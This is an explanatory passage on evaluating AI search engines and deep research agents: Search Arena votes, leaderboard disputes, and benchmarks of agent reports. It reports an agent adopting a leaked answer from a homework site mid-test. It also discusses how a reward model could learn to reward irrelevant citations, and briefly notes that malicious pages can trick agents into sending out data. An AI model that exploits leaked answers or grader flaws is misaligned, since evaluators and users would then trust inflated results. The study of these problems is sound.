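The engine may not have searched the web. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which engines answered from the language model's memory without a live search. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports *Wired*'s finding that some AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers about the United States' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, after it happened. An engine might deny that such an event had happened because it didn't search, found old pages, or ignored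 new ones.

The list of citations is also an incomplete record of what an engine read. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) describes a study of about 14,000 conversations that found a large gap between the pages models had apparently visited and those they cited. Liu, Zhang and Liang measured citation recall of 44.3% on the All Souls essay questions and 63.4% on Natural Questions items with short answers, and suggested that the engines had found less relevant evidence for the essays. To test that explanation, they would have needed the pages that the engines retrieved but did not cite.

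In the Tow Center's test, even correct answers were hard to explain. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, although the magazine blocks Perplexity's crawler. Perplexity may have ignored the block or found the text quoted on other sites.

### A repeat may test a different system

Answers vary even when the product hasn't changed. Google may return a correct overview and an incorrect one for the same query seconds apart, according to the newspaper. If an engine gets a certain question right 70% of the time, then in two attempts on the same day, one will be right and the other wrong 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). CJR ran each query once and warned that repeating the test would probably produce different outputs. An average over hundreds of queries is much steadier than any one answer, but it can still shift when the company changes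 the product.

The BBC's two rounds of testing show how hard it is to interpret a change in scores. In the first round, 51% of 362 answers from December 2024 had a significant issue. In the second, six months later, 37% of 237 answers did. The drop is more than three times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the BBC used paid or business versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second. It also had to settle the questions earlier the second time, so fewer of them covered fast-moving stories, which are the hardest for assistants to answer correctly.

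The versions tested are partly unknown. For the second round, the EBU and BBC could list GPT-4o for ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini, but only "default" for Copilot and Perplexity, which offered no choice of model. By October 16, 2025, shortly before the results came out, ChatGPT's free version had moved to GPT-5. A company can also change the search engine, the filters or its instructions to the model without changing the model's name.

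Results for one product may not hold for another from the same company. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared the sources behind AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared sources by the number of distinct sources in both lists. The average was 0.11, or about two shared sources when each list has nine or ten. The lists differed far more between products than between two runs of the same product, so randomness doesn't explain the gap. In an audit of medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that AI Overviews cited 44% of the pages in Google's top five results and relied more on commercial health publishers.

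An auditor can separate random variation from change by asking each question several times on one day and again on later days. If answers differ more between days than within a day, either the product or the web has changed. Saving the cited pages helps show which facts changed, but the auditor can't make the engine search the saved pages again.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 and scored the answers by hand, with consistency as one of five criteria. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated figures as current or applied the rules of one UK nation to all four. In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over the ten weeks. Daily testing can show when answers changed, but only the company can check whether it had changed the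 model, the search or nothing.

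## Search Arena: public votes on cited answers

On Search Arena, the person who asks a question also picks the better answer, whereas auditors of commercial answer engines choose the questions and judge the answers themselves. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it on March 18, 2025, as a tab on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare language models. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) published and analyzed the first seven weeks of votes.

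### One question and two anonymous answers

Two systems answer a user's question side by side, with clickable citations but without the systems' names. The user can ask follow-up questions and vote at any time for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". Companies format citations differently, which could reveal which system wrote an answer, so the software randomly shows either the company's own format or a standard one.

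By May 8, the site had collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. This is roughly one vote per user, whereas five contractors provided about half of WebGPT's data. The 13 models were 12 search systems from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI, plus a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could not search.

Unlike WebGPT's contractors, Search Arena voters have no instructions to check claims against sources, and they can vote without opening a link. But they know what they wanted from the answer, which a contractor has to guess. This matters because only 19.3% of the prompts asked for a simple fact, while most asked for things like an analysis, a recommendation or help with a problem.

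To check that users weren't voting at random, three experts judged 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Under the assumptions used for WebGPT's raters, this means users and experts each pick the worse answer about 20% of the time. But the experts didn't know what the user had in mind, so some of the disagreements may not be mistakes. The 68% also doesn't show whether voters notice bad citations.

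### From votes to scores

The site ranks systems with the Bradley-Terry statistical model from 1952. WebGPT's reward model uses the same formula but scores each answer separately, while Search Arena gives each system a single strength, β. The site converts these strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google Search ranked first with 1,151 points, and OpenAI's standard GPT-4o search model had 999. By the formula, Gemini has about a 71% chance of beating the GPT-4o model.

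A system's strength can reflect its style as well as its content. To separate the two, the group then running Chatbot Arena added features of the answers to the formula, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here z is how far A's answer exceeds B's on some feature, such as length, and the coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. Each additional feature gets its own γz term. For length, the calculation starts from

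(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This makes 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer. The ratio is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The ratios are then put on a common scale, normally with one standard deviation as the unit.

Suppose two systems are equally strong and A's answer is one unit longer. Miroyan and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.334 for length, so A's chance of winning is

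σ(0.334) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.334)) ≈ 58.3%

The extra length is associated with a rise in A's chance of winning from 50% to 58.3%. If A's chance were 80%, the same difference would raise it to only about 85%. The number of extra words this takes depends on how much the answers vary in length. If one unit were a ratio of 0.25, for example, A's answer would have to be two thirds longer than B's.

### What went with winning

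| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning an even match with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 | 56.8% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting citations were. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues concluded that the presence of citations may influence users, whether or not the cited pages support the answer.

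Longer answers have room for more citations, so the first two rows could partly reflect the same preference. Arena, as the site is now called, tested this in an earlier analysis of about 7,000 of the votes. Length and citation count both remained significant in a model that also included source types.

Some of the other preferences look sensible. For questions asking for a simple fact, the length coefficient was less than half as large, at 0.156. Answers that cited Wikipedia were less likely to win (−0.071), and many users wanted recent news. In one example, a question about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet's sports pages and had more up-to-date information.

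### A language model checks the citations

The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from a much smaller sample than the other two figures. Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations from each of eight question categories, 780 in total, and downloaded more than 20,000 cited pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims paired with the pages they cited. It then read each page and labeled it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it.

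None of the three labels covered partial support, such as a page that confirmed half of a claim, because the prompt reserved "irrelevant" for pages completely unrelated to the claim. When the researchers looked at citations labeled irrelevant, they found some that were loosely related to the claim, and some claims that went slightly beyond their source, so a voter could have found such a page useful without being misled.

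The researchers also excluded samples whose pages they couldn't download, and the pages they did download may have changed since the system read them. People checked some of the labels, but the paper gives no error rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged Google's systems along with their rivals.

Labeling errors would make supporting and irrelevant citations look closer in value to voters than they are. Suppose a supporting citation is worth 4 points to voters and an irrelevant one 1 point, but a fifth of the citations under each label belong under the other. The two groups would then seem to be worth about 3.4 and 1.6 points.

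The sample is also too small to show that voters value supporting and irrelevant citations equally. With 780 votes, and one unit equal to a standard deviation, each coefficient has a standard error of at least 0.07. The 95% interval for the difference between the coefficients therefore extends roughly 0.2 either side of the observed 0.012, so voters could value irrelevant citations much less than supporting ones.

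### Why the result is correlational

Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational" because nobody assigned citations to answers at random. A system that finds more good material may write a fuller answer and attach more citations, some of them irrelevant. If users vote for that answer because it is fuller, the irrelevant citations will appear to have helped. The researchers don't mention controlling for answer length when comparing supporting and irrelevant citations, so both coefficients may partly reflect length.

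An experiment could settle this by showing everyone the same answer but adding irrelevant citations for a random half of users. Search Arena did randomize the format of citations. Standard formatting had a small positive coefficient of 0.044 in Arena's early analysis, and Miroyan and colleagues found no significant effect in the full data.

Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* reports a related experiment in which raters judged deliberately flawed answers. They rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This makes it more plausible that presentation can outweigh accuracy, but the experiment didn't test citations.

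### What a system could learn from these votes

A developer could train a reward model on arena votes, much as OpenAI trained one on its contractors' comparisons. The reward model would learn any feature of an answer that predicts votes, even if that feature doesn't cause people to vote for the answer.

If irrelevant citations themselves win votes, a system trained on these votes would learn to add them, and users would approve. If they only tend to appear in fuller answers, the reward model might still score answers higher for having them. The system could then raise its score by adding citations without making users like the answers any better. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar gap between score and preference when they optimized summaries too hard. Giving the reward model the cited pages would help only if the votes favored citations that support the answer's claims. Otherwise, the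 developer would need a separate measure, such as citation precision.

The effect of each citation may be modest. WebGPT's best-of-64 model led the plain cloned model by 0.75 points on the same kind of scale. Matching that lead at 0.273 points per unit would take nearly three more units of irrelevant citations, assuming the effect keeps adding up. Miroyan and colleagues didn't train a system on the votes, so their data show a risk but don't measure a change in behavior.

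### What a shared arena solves

In an arena, closed systems answer new questions from the same pool of users and are compared with the same rivals, which wasn't true of WebGPT and GopherCite in their developers' tests. Outsiders can make these comparisons without access to any system's weights. Miroyan and colleagues also released the web addresses each system retrieved and its reasoning traces, which auditors of a finished product usually can't get.

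The votes still don't explain why a system wins. The researchers gave ten of the search systems the same 500 questions from SimpleQA, the factual test that Oumi used to audit Google:

| System | Correct on SimpleQA | Win rate in Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 91.2% | 29.3% |

Users clearly preferred Gemini for reasons other than its accuracy on short factual questions. It may have given better analysis or advice, but it also wrote much longer answers. Controlling for length, citation count and types of source brought all the systems' scores closer together.

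Voters only modestly preferred search systems to Gemini 2.5 Pro without search, which won 29% of its 315 comparisons with them and tied 31%. Its preference rate was 44%, counting ties as half.

An arena result also applies only to the version of the system that was entered and to the web as it was during the voting. OpenAI's entries, for example, used its search API, which differs from the search feature in ChatGPT.

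### The dispute over private testing

During those seven weeks, Search Arena accepted no unreleased models and gave no company early access to its data. On the main Chatbot Arena leaderboard, however, a company could test many versions of a model anonymously and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of 2 million comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models in the arena.

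This is best-of-n applied to a leaderboard, so part of the winner's lead is luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. Arena is right, but a company that can publish the higher score and hide the lower one benefits from that noise.

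The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, reporting about 50 points from 20 versions in one passage of their paper and about 100 points from 10 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulated spread between versions was arbitrary.

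Arena's number is about what luck alone would produce. A system with 3,600 votes has a margin of about ±10 points, which implies a standard error of about 5. The luckiest of 50 equally good entries would score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 11 points. The simulated gains are larger because the versions differ in strength, so testing finds a better one. Arena considers that a benefit of testing, but it still gives a company that tests several versions an advantage over one that enters only one.

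An 11-point gain raises a model's chance of winning an even match to only 51.6%, but it can be enough to change the ranking. On the Search Arena leaderboard for February 25, 2026, 11 points separated second place from fifth (Arena, 2026). Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing a tiny share of votes, chosen to have the most effect, can also change which models rank at the top.

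Some of the dispute is about definitions. Arena said the paper undercounted open models, which Arena put at 40.9% of the data rather than 8.8%. But the paper's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena also denied having an "unstated policy" that favored certain companies. Its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and it said any developer could enter several versions if there was capacity. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed anonymous testing of unreleased models. But Arena promised that a future policy would say explicitly that everyone could test multiple versions, which suggests the old one had not made this clear.

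Companies with more models in the arena also collect more of its users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. To measure how much this data helps, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of arena data and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the arena. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

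Arena pointed out that a language model judges the answers in ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show a gain in human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the arena's, but that match might not hold for a model trained on arena prompts. The result is good evidence that companies can tune a model to arena-style questions, but weaker evidence about how much this would raise the model's leaderboard rank.

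At least one company has tuned a model for votes. In April 2025, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They added the public version as a separate entry and promised to change their rules.

### The arena in 2026

Arena's rules, last updated on April 30, 2026, require developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release. Arena treats scores from before the release as preliminary and removes a model if the public version differs. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and that its score will be published. These rules address the Llama 4 problem and prevent companies from withdrawing public models that do badly. But companies can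 still test unreleased versions under code names, which Arena presents as a way for users to influence which ones move forward.

Search Arena had grown about twentyfold by February 2026, to 247,944 votes on 22 models. In October it added systems including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Proprietary models held all of the top 15 places in February, so the leaderboard mainly compares systems that outsiders can't inspect.

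The operator is now a company that sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion and described itself as the neutral third party that AI testing needs. Public rules and released votes are more important because the company sells services to the companies it ranks, though this doesn't show that it favors them.

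Arena has also started to measure faults that voters can miss. Its new alignment ranking covers faults such as attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the funding round. OpenAI's models did well in the preliminary results, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

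## Deep research agents: tests on the live web and on a fixed corpus

Search Arena's voters can read two answers and choose between them in a few minutes. Deep research agents work longer on each question and return reports that few people would check line by line, so researchers mostly test them in other ways. Some ask questions with one short answer. Others have a language model grade each report against a list of criteria, or count how many of an expert's sources the agent found. The results also depend on what the agent can search, and an agent searching the live web may find the test itself.

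### A longer loop with a different reward

A deep research agent searches, opens pages and reads them, as WebGPT did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, describe its work as a history that grows with every step:

H = question, (reasoning₀, action₀, observation₀), (reasoning₁, action₁, observation₁), …

An action is a search or a page visit, and the observation is the result. The agent chooses each action based on the whole history, whereas WebGPT had only a summary of the browser's current state, its quotations and a list of its past actions.

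OpenAI launched its own agent, called deep research, in February 2025. According to *Introducing deep research* (2025), the agent takes 5 to 30 minutes per request, reads files that users upload, and writes Python code to analyze data. OpenAI trained a version of its o3 reasoning model with reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks. The model learned to plan a search over many steps and to backtrack when a line of inquiry failed.

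OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes training tasks with known answers and open-ended tasks that came with a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the response. The reward came from a reasoning model that compared each response with the answer or the rubric, whereas WebGPT's reward came from a model trained to predict contractors' choices. The developer can see the criteria in a rubric, but a model still decides whether a response meets them, so the agent can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes here too.

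The card's account of training omits the number of tasks, the rubrics and the name of the grader, so outsiders know the method in outline but can't repeat it. Users see only a summary of the agent's reasoning, written by a second model, o3-mini.

OpenAI doesn't let the agent construct arbitrary web addresses, to stop malicious pages from tricking it into sending out private data. WebGPT had a similar safeguard.

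OpenAI's deep research has changed several times since its launch. In April 2025 OpenAI added a lighter version that takes over when a user reaches the monthly limit for the full one. In July it combined deep research with a visual browser and a terminal in a new product, described in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Since February 2026, users have been able to restrict the agent's searches to sites they trust.

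### Questions with one short answer

The simplest way to test such an agent is to ask for a fact that is hard to find but easy to check. BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark, does this with questions that each have a single correct answer (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *LIFESEARCH*). Its creators chose each answer before writing the question, according to Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026) in *DR³-Eval*.

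OpenAI's launch announcement includes a question of this kind from another benchmark, GAIA. It asks which nano-compound a certain 2012 conference article in the journal *Scientific Reports* studied, and the only clue is that the article didn't mention plasmons. The agent has to find the right collection of articles and rule out the ones that mention plasmons, while the grader only has to compare a word or two with the answer key.

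A test like this needs no human raters, so its scores don't depend on how strict a laboratory's contractors are. But it measures only whether the agent found the fact, not whether it can write a report that covers a subject, chooses good sources and supports its claims. In their tests of longer reports, Wang, Jin and colleagues found fluent summaries that covered the broad topic but left out figures, dates or sources that the user had asked for.

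Answer keys can also go out of date while the agent reads the current web. When OpenAI tested deep research on facts about people, the grading counted some accurate answers as hallucinations. For example, the agent could correctly list more of a well-known person's children than the key did.

OpenAI hid the answer to the *Scientific Reports* question, along with the rest of the agent's reasoning, to protect the benchmark. If OpenAI had published the answer, agents tested on that question later could have found it online.

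### When an agent finds the test online

Search-time contamination raises a test score because the agent finds the test's questions or answers online while taking it. WebGPT's developers tried to prevent this by blocking pages that overlapped with the question or the reference answer. Wang and colleagues measured how often it happens to newer agents, distinguishing three degrees of it:

| What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
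|---|---|
| Search results pointing to the benchmark, or to sites that host datasets and exam questions | They match the web addresses against known patterns |
| A page with the question's wording or source, but not the answer | They take the longest run of text that the page shares with the question, and divide its length by the question's |
| A page with both the question and the answer | A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and decides |

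They checked the third method against human labels on one test, Medbullets. It caught 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms. On a larger test, MedQA, people reviewed only the cases it flagged and confirmed about 95% of them, so how many leaks it missed there is unknown.

Most of the experiments use Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can run it and inspect every search, page and reasoning step. Two of the researchers work at Tongyi Lab, the part of Alibaba that built the agent. In one example, the agent found the answer to its question on the homework site Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and adopted that answer.

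All six tests cover medicine, where exam questions circulate widely on forums and revision sites. The last column below, calculated from the counts and scores that Wang and colleagues published, leaves out every question whose answer the agent found.

| Test | Questions | Answer found online | Score | Score without those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24%) | 87.3% | 84.7% |
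| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (8%) | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3%) | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (3%) | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, subset | 149 | 3 (2%) | 24.8% | 23.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (1%) | 40.6% | 40.3% |

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%, a figure they link to Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on that benchmark overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions for which no benchmark-related site appeared in the search results, a difference that matches the reported figure. But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, so leaked answers can't account for more than 2 points.

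The rest of the difference comes from questions where a suspicious address appeared but the agent never found the answer. The agent scored 29.2% on the questions with such addresses, 8.4 points more than on the others. The gap is only slightly more than one standard error because the groups are so small. On MedQA and MedMCQA the agent did worse on questions with suspicious addresses, so these addresses alone are poor evidence that a score is too high.

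For MedMCQA, however, 4% may be too low. Leaving out the leaked questions lowers the score by 2.6 points, which is the right correction if the agent would have done as well on them without the leaks as it did on the other questions. A more pessimistic assumption is that searching would not have helped on them at all without the leaks. The agent got 95% of the leaked questions right, but it scored 72.5% on the whole test without web search. If it would also have scored 72.5% on the leaked questions, the leaks added about 5.4 points, more than a third of its total gain from searching.

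The step-by-step records also show that a leak takes effect quickly. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was correct 19% of the time before it came across the leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. The 19% figure is somewhat too low because the researchers counted steps without a provisional answer as wrong.

### What a list of addresses can show

No such record exists for Google's Gemini Deep Research. Wang and colleagues could see only its final answers, its summaries and the addresses of the pages it visited. They compared those pages with the first 100 MedQA questions and checked the matches by hand. For 60 of the questions, Gemini had visited a page that contained both the question and the answer.

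That is far more than the 3% they found for Tongyi on the full test, but the methods differ. For Tongyi, the researchers could examine the text the agent had retrieved. An address doesn't show which part of a page Gemini read, or whether it changed its answer afterwards. Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so leaks can't have added much on these questions. They could matter far more on a test the model can't already pass from memory.

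Results from two smaller systems suggest how much the rate depends on where an agent searches. Step Deep Research, whose search favours Chinese sites, visited pages with the answer for 9% of the same questions. Valyu, which appears to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, visited such pages for none of them, but its rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test whose questions come from PubMed articles.

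Whether that last result is contamination is debatable. PubMedQA consists of research questions that can be answered with yes, no or maybe, and normally supplies the abstract of the relevant article. An agent that finds the article has located the best available evidence, which is what a user would want. A page of exam answers on a homework site is different, because someone treating a real patient won't find such a page for their case.

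Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release search queries and intermediate evidence along with the final report, and that testers restrict agents to a closed set of documents.

### Three places to search

A tester can leave the searching to each product, give every model the same search tools, or save the documents in advance. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach and LifeSearch takes the second. DR³-Eval and part of the test in *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) use saved documents.

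| | TaxoBench | LifeSearch | DR³-Eval | DRBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where agents search | Each product's own search | The live web, with the same search engine and page reader for all | A separate set of saved pages for each task | A July 2026 copy of English Wikipedia for 7 models; their own search for 9 agents |
| Tasks | 72 survey topics in AI | 203 requests from daily life and work | 100 tasks that come with a user's files | 144 questions in 24 domains |
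| Systems | 7 products | 12 models | 8 models | 16 agents |
| Score | Share of the experts' 3,815 cited papers that the agent lists | Weighted share of 4,014 criteria met | Average of six measures | Coverage of 44,102 relations between topics |
| Judge | None needed for this score | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mainly GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Best result | OpenAI's deep research, 20.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 63.4% | Claude Sonnet 4, 65.6% with the largest sets of pages | Claude Opus 5, 57.0% with its own search |

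The percentages in the last row measure different things, so they can't be compared with one another.

### Products tested through their interfaces

In November and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave seven products the topics of published survey articles and asked for the important papers on each, arranged in categories. OpenAI's deep research listed 20.9% of the papers cited in the surveys, Gemini 15.2%, and the weakest product, ByteDance's Doubao, 3.2%.

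No agent should be expected to score 100%, because two experts writing on the same topic would cite different papers. The researchers had no human searchers to compare the agents with. The surveys' sets of papers average 53, while OpenAI's agent listed about 35, so it would have scored only around 67% even if every paper it listed had been in the survey's set. The experts had cited about 29% of the papers it listed.

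The products didn't all receive the same instructions. Zhang and colleagues told three of them to list only papers available on a particular preprint site. Gemini's prompt wrongly described every topic as belonging to "LLM alignment", which can only have hurt its results. The 5.7-point gap between Gemini and OpenAI's agent is therefore weak evidence that one product is better than the other.

Contamination was possible here as well, because each survey's reference list is the answer key. The agents listed the source survey itself 119 times, 77 of them by Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang and colleagues point out that the survey doesn't count as one of its own cited papers, so listing it can't raise the score. An agent could still have copied from the reference list, but Qwen found only 4.4% of the papers, so it evidently copied little.

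Over three runs, OpenAI's agent averaged 17.8%, about 3 points below the headline figure. The researchers later tested newer models through their APIs, with the survey's title removed from the prompt, and the best score rose to 25.1%. Qwen3.8-Max, which got that score, listed 171 papers per topic, but the experts had cited only 8% of them.

An outside tester also has to know which version of a product answered. Under limits OpenAI announced in April 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscriber could make 25 deep research requests a month. The full version handled requests up to a lower limit, and a lighter version handled the rest. Running 72 topics on one such account would mean waiting for new quotas and might mix answers from the two versions.

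Zhang and colleagues released their benchmark and scoring code but kept the seven products' reports private, partly because the reports contain the companies' proprietary outputs. Outsiders therefore can't judge these reports again, though they can do so with WebGPT's published answers.

### The same search tools for every model

LifeSearch comes from the Chinese company Tencent. Wang, Jin and colleagues built one program that lets a model search the web, open pages and run code, and they ran 12 models through it within a few days in August 2026. Differences in search engine, page reader and date therefore can't explain much of the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.4% and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.1%. Tencent's own Hy4 Preview finished third, below 50%.

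Experts wrote and weighted about 20 pass-or-fail criteria for each request, such as whether the report states a product's price on a given date. A report's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the weight of all the criteria.

To choose a judge, the researchers compared several models' verdicts with human labels for 402 criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, matching 84% of the labels. If its mistakes are random and equally likely in both directions, the correction applied earlier to WebGPT's 56% would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score to about 70% and lower the last-placed Gemini-3.6-Flash's score from 34.7% to about 28%. The ranking would stay the same, but the gaps between models would be wider than the reported scores show.

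People also ranked complete reports from seven of the models on 30 of the tasks. Their ranking matched the automatic ranking for 19 of the 21 pairs of models, including all pairs among the top four.

The shared program itself causes some failures. GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao sometimes replied with a question for the user instead of starting work. Nobody was there to answer, so the run could end without a report. In a real product, the user would reply, and the question might have led to a better report.

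GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps per task, and GLM-5.2, which came second to last, averaged 11. Across the 12 models, those that took more steps tended to score higher. The test can't show how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead comes from taking more steps and how much from reading well, because each model decided when to stop.

Everyone used the same search tools, but the web pages behind them weren't saved, so someone who repeats the test in 2027 will search different pages. In August, some agents were already using current figures when the request had specified an earlier cutoff.

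### A fixed corpus

Two projects from 2025 had already replaced the live web with saved documents. BrowseComp-Plus pairs short-answer questions with a fixed collection that includes deliberately distracting pages. DeepResearchGym tests long reports, using one large archive for all its questions. Xie and colleagues wanted a test closer to a real assignment, in which people also supply their own files.

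They collected reports, spreadsheets, images and videos from volunteers, mostly students, and built a separate set of web pages around each volunteer's material. A set contains three kinds of pages:

- supportive pages, which together hold the evidence needed for the task
- distractors, which look relevant but are outdated, one-sided or wrong
- noise, which comes from searches on related but unhelpful terms

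They wrote the request only after that, and made sure it required both the files and the web evidence. They kept 100 of the 280 candidate tasks.

This design let Xie and colleagues add clutter while keeping the task and the supportive pages the same, which is impossible on the live web. When the set grew from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens, the share of necessary documents that Claude Sonnet 4 cited fell from 65% to 49%, while the share of its claims that their sources supported fell only from 87% to 82%. Clutter mainly kept the agent from finding evidence and had less effect on how accurately it reported what it found. The models in this test date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of current ability.

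To check the judge, four experts reviewed 50 of the reports. Xie and colleagues describe the automatic scores as agreeing strongly with the experts' scores.

They also let two models use the live web for some of the English tasks. The overall scores barely changed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro going from 57.1 to 57.8 and Qwen3-235B from 48.3 to 48.0. They conclude that the saved pages are a reliable substitute for the web. Some individual measures changed more, though. On the live web, Qwen found more of the information it needed but cited 28% of the necessary documents instead of 36%. Two models are also too few to show whether a saved corpus would rank a larger set of models in the same order as the live web.

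### Wikipedia as the corpus and as the answer key

Huang, Yan and colleagues used a single corpus for everything, the English Wikipedia as it stood at the start of July 2026. They began with an article and followed its links up to three steps out. Each link became a criterion: does the report cover the relationship between these two topics? A typical question has about 300 of these hidden criteria. The final score combines breadth, meaning how many main directions a report covers, with depth, meaning how far it follows each of them:

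score = √(breadth × depth)

A report with 80% breadth and 20% depth would score 40%, less than the 50% average of the two, so weakness in either one lowers the score a lot.

The judge's verdicts matched human-reviewed labels well, with an F1 score of 0.89 on 3,695 labels (1 would be perfect agreement). Three experts also rated 72 complete reports. Their rankings of the agents for each question correlated with the automatic rankings at 0.83 on average.

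Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% with the Wikipedia copy and 36.5% with its own web search. The copy probably helped because it restricted the agent to Wikipedia, which is also where the criteria come from. The two settings also used different research procedures, so the gap doesn't measure the quality of Qwen's search. It does mean that the seven models tested with the copy can't be ranked against the nine agents that used their own search.

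Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, but another Claude model had chosen the links and written the questions and criteria. Huang and colleagues tested for favoritism by rebuilding ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a model from a different company. Claude Opus 5 still led Grok 4.5, its closest rival, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. Ten cases are too few to show how much of the original lead came from using a Claude model to build the cases.

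### The price of control

When a tester replaces an agent's search tool, the test no longer measures the product that people use. OpenAI and Google decide which index their agents query, which sites they skip and how results are ordered, and these choices affect the reports their users get. A test with shared tools can show which model makes better use of the same material, but someone choosing a subscription needs to know how well the whole product works.

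A shared search also favors some models over others. Xie and colleagues ran three models on the same saved pages with three different search components. Two of the components match texts by meaning, as WebGLM's retriever did, and the third counts matching words. The table shows the share of necessary documents that each model cited.

| Model | OpenAI's component | Alibaba's component | Word matching |
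|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 37% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 36% | 23% |

Gemini leads GPT-4.1 by 13 points with OpenAI's component but by less than 2 with Alibaba's. The order of the three models never changes, but a tester who used only one component would judge the gaps between them very differently depending on which one it was. GLM-4.7's score fell little when search was poor, perhaps because it wrote better queries or kept searching.

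A model can still answer from memory when the corpus is saved. Every model in DRBench Pro has probably trained on Wikipedia, and an agent can cover a relationship in its report without looking it up. DR³-Eval is better protected because its tasks depend on private files. When Xie and colleagues removed the supportive pages, agents did about as badly as with no pages.

OpenAI's setting for trusted sites offers a partial compromise. A tester could use it to keep the real product away from exam sites and dataset hosts while still testing the product's own search, but the pages on the permitted sites could change between runs.

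### How far open agents allow replication

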